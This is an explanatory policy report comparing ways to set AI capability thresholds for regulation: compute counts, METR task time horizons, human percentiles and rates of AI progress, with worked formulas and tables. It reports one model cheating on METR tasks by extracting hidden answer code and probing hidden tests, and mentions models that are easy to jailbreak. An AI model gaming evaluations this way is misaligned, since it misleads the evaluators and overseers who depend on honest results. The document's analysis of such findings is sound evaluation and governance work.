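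The compute limits in the two bans differ by a factor of 1,000. Training the 70-billion-parameter Llama model again would take six times the compute MIRI allows, while Aguirre's cap would allow 26 times the compute used to train the 405-billion-parameter model. Both proposals rest on judgements about how much margin humanity needs, since nobody has measured how much compute it takes to produce an uncontrollable model.

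*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would enforce a compute ceiling through chip hardware, tracking and export controls. It also suggests that regulators lower the ceiling when a new model matches an older one on a broad set of tests with less compute. If the older model took 10^25 operations and the new one 4 × 10^24, for example, a proportional cut would lower a ceiling of 10^25 to 4 × 10^24. Regulators would still have to choose the tests, and the paper calls for a substantial safety margin until testing improves.

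### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training compute thresholds*, defend compute as a first filter but not as the only basis for choosing safeguards. The number is available before a model exists, and outsiders can check it because a large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and leaves traces in cloud companies' records. The check also costs little compared with weeks of expert testing. Because compute is expensive, most small companies and universities fall below a high threshold.

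Al Ramiah and colleagues add that testers can find only the dangers they look for. A compute threshold can flag a model whose dangerous abilities nobody has thought to test, if unknown dangers also grow with compute. This is a good reason to set some limit before testing, but it does not help a regulator decide where to set it.

### Capability that the count misses

Hooker (2024), who then led a research lab at the AI developer Cohere, argues in *On the limitations of compute thresholds as a governance strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support fixed thresholds. Small recent models often outperform large older ones. Falcon 180B, released in 2023 with 180 billion parameters, performed worse than a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters released the following year. By the formula above, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24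 operations (on 3.5 trillion tokens), and training the Llama model took about a fifth as many, 7.2 × 10^23.

A regulator cannot assume that a developer's most capable model is also the one trained with the most compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, although GPT-5 scored higher on tests. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, the stage after pre-training in which a model is trained on tasks such as mathematics and coding, and had apparently started from a smaller model. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, and Epoch expected compute to rise again in the next generation. A compute threshold would put the two models in the wrong order only if it fell between their compute totals.

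The EU counts the compute that a provider spends on post-training, but the formula 6 × P × D can underestimate it because it covers only the tokens that the provider enters. If a model writes a hundred attempts at a problem and is trained on the best ten, an estimate based on those ten leaves out most of the compute. The Commission therefore requires providers to include discarded attempts when they generate training data that they do not publish.

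The EU's count excludes the compute used to run a finished model. Generating text takes about 2 × P operations per token, so a million tokens of reasoning from the 70-billion-parameter model take about 1.4 × 10^17 operations, 45 million times less than its training took. A user can pay for long reasoning, or for many attempts at one task, and may get much better results from a model whose training compute has not changed. Aguirre's limit on operations per second is partly a response to this.

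The Carnegie Endowment (2025) objects that California's threshold does not cover DeepSeek's latest models, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found far easier to hijack and jailbreak (prompt into breaking their safety rules) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These tests measured safeguards, so they do not prove that the models have dangerous abilities. But weak safeguards matter more as a model becomes more capable, and a compute threshold does not measure them.

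### Distillation, splitting and counting rules

In distillation, developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student acquires part of the teacher's ability with much less compute. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model teaches a 70-billion-parameter student that trains on 15 trillion tokens. The student's own training takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the cut-point. Counting the teacher's training would raise the total to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it.

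Providers must count the compute used to generate synthetic training text if they keep that text private. A teacher of this size uses about 8.1 × 10^11 operations per token. Generating one trillion tokens would add 8 × 10^23 operations, leaving the student's total below the 10^25 threshold. Generating all 15 trillion would add 1.2 × 10^25 and put the total above that threshold. However, the Commission exempts the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. A provider could therefore reduce its count to 6.3 × 10^24 by publishing the 15 trillion tokens, without changing the student.

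One reason not to count a teacher model's training compute toward its students is that a large model may teach hundreds of small ones, and counting its compute in full for each would put even a narrow student in the top level. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 compromised by covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million.

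A provider cannot avoid the EU threshold by stopping a run and starting another on the same model, because the Commission adds up the compute from all the stages. If a developer merges the parameters of several models into one, the Commission also counts the training of each of them. Splitting the work between companies is an easier way to avoid the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the addition is 22% of the original, so under the one-third rule the second company does not become a provider, as long as it isn't acting on the first one's behalf. If the first company had done the extra training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission. The Commission could still designate the model in either case. California instead adds the original run to any later training by the developer.

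### How far a fixed number drifts

If better algorithms improve the efficiency of training by a factor g each year, then after t years a model trained with T operations matches one that would have taken

T × g^t

operations at the start. With a threefold improvement each year, the factor after two years is 3 × 3 = 9. A developer could then stay just below 10^25 with a model as capable as one that had needed 9 × 10^25.

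Published estimates of g vary. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses a halving time of 16 months, the same figure that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 for image recognition.

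| Time for efficiency to double | Improvement per year | Earlier compute that 10^25 matches after two years | Compute that then gives the original 10^25 ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 7.6 months | 3 times | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 28 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^23 |

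The EU's threshold dates from 2023. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that took 10^25 operations then would take about 3.7 × 10^23 three years later, not far above the threshold for ordinary general-purpose models. These figures describe average performance, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or more slowly.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that better algorithms also benefit the developers with the most compute. New abilities should therefore still tend to appear first in the largest models, which a compute threshold can identify. This is useful if the aim is to examine each new ability when it first appears. It helps less with a skill such as designing a pathogen, which remains dangerous even after better models exist.

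### How experts divided

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey from September and October 2024 in which 166 of the 379 experts invited took part. The researchers came from institutions including the OECD and the University of Oxford. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though not everyone answered every question.

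| Statement about training compute | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Regulators should not use it alone to judge whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Companies should do extra risk assessments above the threshold | 0.97 |
| Thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be at least two compute thresholds | 0.24 |
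| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

The experts disagreed more about having some compute thresholds than about any other statement in the survey. Capability thresholds averaged 1.13 and risk thresholds 1.07. The experts were also unusually unsure about the number of compute tiers, and 13.7% chose "I don't know" on whether there should be at least two.

Private-sector participants averaged −0.17 on using compute to identify systems for further scrutiny, while the others averaged 0.79. Companies would bear the cost of that scrutiny, which may explain part of the gap, but their staff may also know more about how easily a developer could get around a threshold. The survey cannot separate these explanations. Schuett and colleagues caution that their questions may have suggested that thresholds are desirable. The experts also answered before GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 came out.

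In a separate public consultation with 45 participants, 26 wanted compute thresholds only alongside other kinds of threshold. Three thought compute was enough by itself, and four strongly opposed using it.

### Revising the numbers

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. It noted in 2024 that it could also add further thresholds. The Commission states in its guidelines that "high-impact capabilities" do not refer to a fixed level of ability, which supports raising the threshold as the most advanced models use more compute.

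The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice want the 10^25 compute threshold raised. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and warn that the threshold may soon no longer identify the right models. MLex reported their call in July 2025 (*Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code*, 2025). The Commission's Joint Research Centre then published six studies on classifying models, including one on compute thresholds (European Commission, *New JRC collection*, 2025). By April 2026, EU governments had also called for an update, and observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months. The Commission had not committed to a change (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

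The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly to address implementation problems, but did not change the threshold, which was still 10^25 in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026. A timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, lists no new threshold.

California legislators made the state's threshold harder to change by removing a power for the Attorney General to adjust the definition of a developer. The state's Department of Technology will instead recommend whether to update the definitions, first by 1 January 2027 and then every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The legislature would then have to pass a new law to change them. Developers can plan around a threshold that changes slowly, but models become more capable at the same level of compute as training becomes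 more efficient. If efficiency doubles every 8 months, then after each year without an update, a model trained with just under 10^26 operations can match one that would have needed 2.8 times as much compute a year earlier.

Hooker suggests a cut-point that adjusts automatically, such as a percentile of the models released in a given year. This would keep the share of models in the top level roughly constant without a new vote each time. But a developer could no longer be sure before training which level its model would fall into, because that would depend on what its competitors released.

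## Human task time and human percentile as the measured quantity

Hooker's percentile would compare models with one another, but regulators can also compare them with people. One measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a person would need to do them. Another is the share of skilled adults the model outperforms. Both measure what a model can do, so more efficient training does not make them outdated as it does a compute threshold, but they can be measured only once a model exists.

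### From task times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research non-profit METR, proposed measuring AI ability by task length. It defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are. The model is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

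METR (2026) introduced the current suite of 228 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* to replace an earlier set of 170. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they range in length from a few seconds to more than 20 hours. Each task comes with instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure.

METR measures a task's length by hiring professionals with about five years' experience on average, timing them, and taking the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate.

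The model then attempts every task six to eight times in a harness that gives it tools and limits its time and text. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating before METR counts the successes.

Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR summarises the decline with an S-shaped logistic curve over the logarithm of human time. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, gives a formula that simplifies to

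p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β),

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are two numbers that differ from model to model. When t equals h, the fraction t ÷ h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how sharply success falls off around that point. A computer searches for the h and β that make the recorded successes and failures most probable. Because tasks from one family resemble each other, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as 4 unrelated ones.

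### One curve, several horizons

Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and a slope of 0.6 fits its published results. Its 80% horizon is then

12 × (1/0.8 − 1)^(1/0.6) = 12 × 0.25^1.67 ≈ 1.2 hours,

or about 71 minutes. At 90% the same curve gives 18 minutes, and at 95% about 5. If a regulator drew a line at eight hours, Opus 4.6 would be above it at a success rate of 50% and far below it at 80%. A threshold of "eight hours" is incomplete without a success rate.

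The choice of success rate should depend on the consequences of failure. A 50% rate may be enough for an attacker who can easily try again, but not for a company that lets a model run its payroll. Trying again also helps less than a 50% rate suggests. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so repeated attempts would solve only about two-thirds of them. If each attempt instead had an independent 50% chance of success, eight attempts would solve an average of 255 out of 256 tasks.

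Regulators cannot simply pick a very high success rate. Thomas Kwa, a co-author of the original paper, estimates in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. Even the 80% horizon is partly a by-product of the 50% horizon. A single slope has to fit the whole curve, so a model that improves on tasks it seldom solves can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

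### A ladder of hours

Suppose a regulator set cut-points at 1 hour, 8 hours (one working day) and 40 hours (one working week). Level 0 would be below 1 hour, level 1 from 1 to 8 hours, level 2 from 8 to 40 hours, and level 3 above 40 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, lists the horizons in METR's data file as of 6 October 2026. The brackets below give each horizon's 95% confidence interval and the levels it covers.

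| Model | 50% horizon | Level at 50% | 80% horizon | Level at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 1 (1–2) | 49 min (21–105) | 0 (0–1) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 1 (1–2) | 66 min (32–132) | 1 (0–1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 2 (1–3) | 70 min (27–170) | 1 (0–1) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 1 (1–2) | 90 min (52–159) | 1 (0–1) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 1 (1–2) | 54 min (24–109) | 0 (0–1) |
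| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 2 (2–3) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) | 1 (1) |

Four of the six models drop a level when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. The ranking also changes, as Opus 4.6's horizon is almost twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's at 50% but shorter at 80%.

Eleven of the twelve intervals contain a cut-point, so the regulator would also need a rule for those cases. METR calculates the intervals by resampling its data at random many times (first task families, then tasks, then attempts) and refitting the curve each time. Their width mostly reflects how much the result depends on which tasks are in the suite. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, since both are tested on the same tasks.

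These values include a correction that METR made on 3 March 2026. Its fitting program had penalised steep curves by subtracting β² from the quantity it maximised. This flattened every curve slightly, and for a strong model a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task. According to METR, the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Metavert reports that the horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to 12, so with a cut-point at 13 hours, the correction alone would have moved the model down a level.

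Some choices that are not errors have a larger effect. Excluding the public tasks, which are about 15% of the total, lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is level 1 on the ladder above. Almost all of the difference comes from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR also tried to remove the effect of errors in the human times, which lowered the horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, again level 1. That adjustment is very uncertain, and METR cannot rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

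A model can get a shorter horizon by solving more tasks. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, the model occasionally fails very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper and fall to 50% at a shorter task length. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a blog post by shash42, describes a related distortion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, yet METR estimated its horizon at 59 minutes, because the model solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks and those failures lowered the curve.

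Changing the task suite also changes the estimates. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimate for a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. A legal threshold would therefore have to specify which version of the suite to use.

### Why equal ratios of time are not equal steps

METR's curve assumes that, for a given model, every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, examined this assumption in October 2026, using METR's 228 tasks and the results of 26 models.

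They draw on item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing. It assigns an ability to each test-taker and a difficulty to each question, and estimates both together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between the two:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

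A pupil whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one more unit of ability raises that chance to 73%. Applied to AI models instead of pupils, the method estimates how hard each task is for the models. Statisticians can then compare that difficulty with the time people take to do the task.

Nguyen and Fithian make the comparison in two ways. Their simpler method replaces the straight line between the logarithm of human time and difficulty with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. They constrain the spline never to fall and use the same one for all the AI models. Their fuller method is an item-response model in which a task's difficulty is the value on the spline plus one deviation for its family and another for the task itself.

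The fuller method also accounts for the correlation between repeated runs of the same task. A standard logistic fit that assumes independent runs would predict that about 60% of the sets of attempts at a task were all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%, so extra runs of the same task add less information than independent runs would.

The fitted spline rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for AI models than one that takes 3 minutes. A model therefore needs far less extra ability to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

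Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of human time adds 1 unit of difficulty outside the flat stretch and 0.1 inside it. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so going from 3 minutes to 30, inside the flat stretch, would take 0.33 units of ability, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, outside it, would take 3.3. Levels set a factor of ten apart in time horizon would therefore not be equal steps in ability. In engineering's safety integrity levels, by contrast, each factor of ten is the same proportional cut in failures.

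Nguyen and Fithian checked the result by repeatedly setting aside about a fifth of the task families, fitting the curves to the rest, and predicting the results on those set aside. Both of their methods predicted better than a logistic curve with a common slope on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 period. For the strongest models, the three methods give nearly the same results. Cut-points at an hour, a day or a week therefore fall outside the flat stretch, but a cut-point at ten minutes would separate models of almost equal ability.

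Once Nguyen and Fithian had rescaled the abilities estimated by the fuller method, those abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with a squared correlation of 0.996. The horizons from their own method matched METR's less closely. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's chart may in effect show a general ability at software tasks, expressed in minutes and hours.

A regulator could set levels on the ability scale itself, where equal steps mean equal changes in the odds of success. The Epoch Capabilities Index takes a similar approach across many benchmarks. But few people outside the field would know what a model with an ability of 2.7 can do. The time horizon is appealing because it is measured in hours of work.

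### Where the scale ends

No task in METR's suite takes a person more than 30 hours, so the one-week cut-point at 40 hours is outside the tested range. Placing a model there requires extending the curve, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same pattern as shorter ones. The relationship could flatten again or become steeper, and a straight-line fit would not show either change.

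METR's task suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for only five of them. The Decoder reports that just five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or longer. The estimated lengths of the longest tasks are probably too high, because the highest values in a set of noisy estimates tend to be overestimates. Since May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

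METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same type of harness. METR counts as cheating any exploitation of faults in the test environment or use of methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests checked. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how analysts treat these runs.

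| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Level on the ladder above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 h | 5–40 h | 2 |
| Leave out | 71 h | 13–11,400 h | 3 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 h | Not given | 3 |

Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do, although finding a hidden answer also takes skill that is relevant to hacking. Leaving the cheating runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

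METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" capability threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in capabilities. OpenAI had to approve the published report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

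GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme case of a wider problem. According to Metavert, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 found that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that scoring programs had marked as successes. The wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats, so the measured result depends partly on the harness.

### What METR claims for the measure

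METR compares a two-hour task to work that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knows the project would be faster. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions, a result a program can check, and no colleagues to consult. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean a model can do an employee's daily work. A thousand one-hour problems are not equivalent to a thousand-hour task either, since a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could solve them in parallel.

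Horizons differ widely between fields. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks. At that ratio, a 12-hour software horizon would correspond to 7 to 18 minutes on the screen-based tasks. In some fields, human time is a poor guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of video understanding in which human time had little correlation with AI success, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similar result across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A threshold for help with biological weapons would need its own tasks and a check that human time predicts AI success on them.

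In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a very small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR has been open about the lack of realism. It also acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people it timed, which would shorten every task and therefore every horizon. Kwa argues that consistency matters more than the exact convention. The task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so moderate errors in them hardly affect the estimated rate of progress.

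That defence works for a trend but not for a threshold, because a regulator applying a threshold needs an accurate figure for each model. METR's researchers trust those individual figures less than the trend. Kwa considers the long-run trend the important result and has "no idea" whether the true horizon for Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), most of them at Google DeepMind, grade AI systems by the share of people they outperform. Their paper, *Levels of AGI*, replaces a single, disputed threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a series of stages.

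| Level | Name | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | None |
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4 | Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than all humans |

The paper compares a system with people who have the relevant skill, which for English writing means adults who are literate and fluent in English. Each level has a narrow and a general version. Among narrow systems, the paper puts the chess computer Deep Blue at level 4 and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at level 5. Among general systems, it puts ChatGPT at level 1. A general system has to reach a level's percentile on most cognitive tasks, but the paper does not list the tasks or specify what share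 of them is enough.

Steps between percentiles are uneven, much like steps between time horizons. If a skill follows a bell curve, the 90th percentile is 1.3 standard deviations above the 50th, and the 99th is another 1.0 above the 90th. The best person in a million is 2.4 above the 99th. Level 4 would then cover slightly more ground than levels 2 and 3 together.

Measuring the upper percentiles also requires a large sample. In a random sample of 100 skilled adults, there is a 37% chance that nobody belongs to the top 1%, so a model that beat everyone in the sample might still not be at level 4. METR typically has about four human attempts per task, which is enough to estimate a rough typical time but far too few to estimate a percentile.

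Human percentile cannot distinguish between systems that outperform every human. Chess programs have become much stronger since Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but any two that beat every human have the same percentile. This is a problem for safety, because a model slightly better than the best human hacker would be at the same level as one that is far better. Chess players instead use Elo ratings, which are calculated from the results of games and have no upper limit. Like the Rasch model, the Elo system makes the expected result depend on the difference between two ratings. A time horizon can also keep rising after a model has passed the best human at short tasks, but only as long as people can complete the longer tasks and someone can afford to time them.

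Later proposals have focused on the missing list of tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and divides ability into ten areas, each worth 10% of the total. The areas are drawn from a psychological theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The total can hide large gaps. GPT-5, for example, scored close to zero on storing long-term memories.

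*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes giving the same tests to AI models and to a representative sample of adults, then reporting where each model falls in the human distribution for each of ten mental abilities. A regulator would get ten results for each model instead of one level, and would have to decide which abilities matter for a given danger. Percentiles among ordinary adults would also reach their maximum sooner than percentiles among skilled adults, because a model can program better than everyone in a general sample and still be worse than a professional.

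## Thresholds on the speed of AI progress

Time horizons and human percentiles measure what one model can do. For AI research ability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds on how fast AI improves. Measuring that speed requires at least two models, the dates they appeared, and an earlier rate for comparison.

### Why companies use a rate

AI models that help build their successors could speed up AI progress, with each model doing more of the research and so bringing the next one sooner. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Helping to build a successor harms nobody in itself, but dangerous abilities in hacking or weapons design could then arrive faster than anyone can build protection against them, and developers would have less time to test each model.

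In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) base their thresholds for hacking and biological weapons on expected harm. They consider this approach infeasible for automated AI research, which has no precedent, so they base those thresholds on the speed of AI progress instead.

Anthropic also found a fixed level of ability hard to apply. From March 2025, one of its thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach this threshold. But Anthropic (2026) conceded that such a judgment was becoming harder to establish and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

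A rate of progress is a lagging measure. The research behind a new model takes place before that model exists, so a jump in its scores reflects, at most, help from older models. Anterola and colleagues accept this delay because they want a minimum standard that every company could adopt.

### What the three companies wrote

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July 2026, gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a capability level at which Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for reasons that probably include automated research.

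| Company and version | Speed-up | Compared with | Duration | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | 2 times | The rate expected without significant AI help, and the fastest extended rate seen without it | Two years' progress in one, observed or expected | Automation plausibly explains a substantial part |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | 5 times | 2024 | "Several months" | The model causes the improvement |
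| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | "Substantially accelerating" | "Historical rates" | Not stated | Developers have used the model to speed up AI development |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies the factor of five to a "generational" improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3. To meet the threshold, an improvement of that size would have to take about four weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Google issued a newer edition of its own framework in 2026.

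Anthropic made its test stricter in July 2026 by adding a comparison with the fastest earlier rate. Suppose that progress would have slowed to 40% of its earlier pace without AI, but AI help kept it steady. Progress would be 2.5 times as fast as expected without AI, which would have met the previous version of the test. It wouldn't meet the current version, because progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue instead of accelerating. The drawback is that AI could take over much of the research without meeting the speed test, leaving only the test of replacing all the researchers.

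*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, argues that OpenAI's threshold would allow about three years of progress before it applied. That figure depends on how long "several months" is. At five times the 2024 pace, three months would produce 15 months of progress, while three years of progress would take about seven months. The critique also faults OpenAI for not defining a generational improvement. It proposes instead that development halt when METR's 50% time horizon, measured by an independent body, reaches two months. Nobody can measure such a horizon yet, because it is far longer than the longest task in METR's suite.

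### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

To compare speeds, analysts need a scale that covers several years of models. Most benchmarks are too hard for early models or too easy for recent ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D))).

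This is the Rasch model with a slope added and whole benchmarks in place of single questions. The AI models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. If old models were tested on easy benchmarks, new models on hard ones, and some models on both, the overlap is enough to place all of them on one scale.

The formula depends only on differences between C and D, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change its predictions. Doubling them all and halving the slopes would also leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

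The scale's zero is arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius, so a model at 150 is not 15% more able than one at 130. Gains can still be compared, because different anchors would multiply every gain by the same factor and leave the ratio of two speeds unchanged.

How much one point changes a model's test score depends on the benchmark. If the benchmark's slope is 0.1, gaining ten points raises a model's score from 50% to 73%, and gaining ten more raises it to 88%. Equal gains in points do not necessarily mean equal gains in research ability.

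Anthropic calculates its own version of the index from a different set of benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Anterola and colleagues cite evidence that the choice of benchmarks has little effect on the slope of the trend. They prefer the index to METR's time horizon, which they judged close to saturation by May 2026.

### A common rule and the case of Claude Mythos Preview

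Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold that could fit all three companies' wordings, in which a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They link Anthropic's factor of two to OpenAI's factor of five by counting progress beyond the normal amount. A year at double speed brings two years of progress, and three months at five times the normal speed bring 15 months, so each adds one extra year.

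The rule for a new model is

speed-up = (gain in points ÷ years between releases) ÷ r₀,

where r₀ is the company's earlier trend in points per year. The gain runs from the company's latest frontier model that is at least three months older. A frontier model here is one that scored higher than all the company's previous models. The company has crossed the threshold if the speed-up reaches 5. The baseline r₀ has to come from a fixed period, since one that moved forward in time would rise with the acceleration and hide it.

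Anterola and colleagues apply the rule to Claude Mythos Preview, using scores that they read from a chart in Anthropic's system card.

| Model | Release | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 122 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 138 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 145 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 152 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 161 |

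Opus 4.6 came out only 61 days before Mythos Preview, so the comparison is with Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days before:

(161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year.

For the baseline they use the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

(138 − 122) ÷ 357 × 365 ≈ 16.4 points a year.

The speed-up is 2.66, well short of 5. Comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, which the three-month rule excludes, would give 3.29. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach 5.

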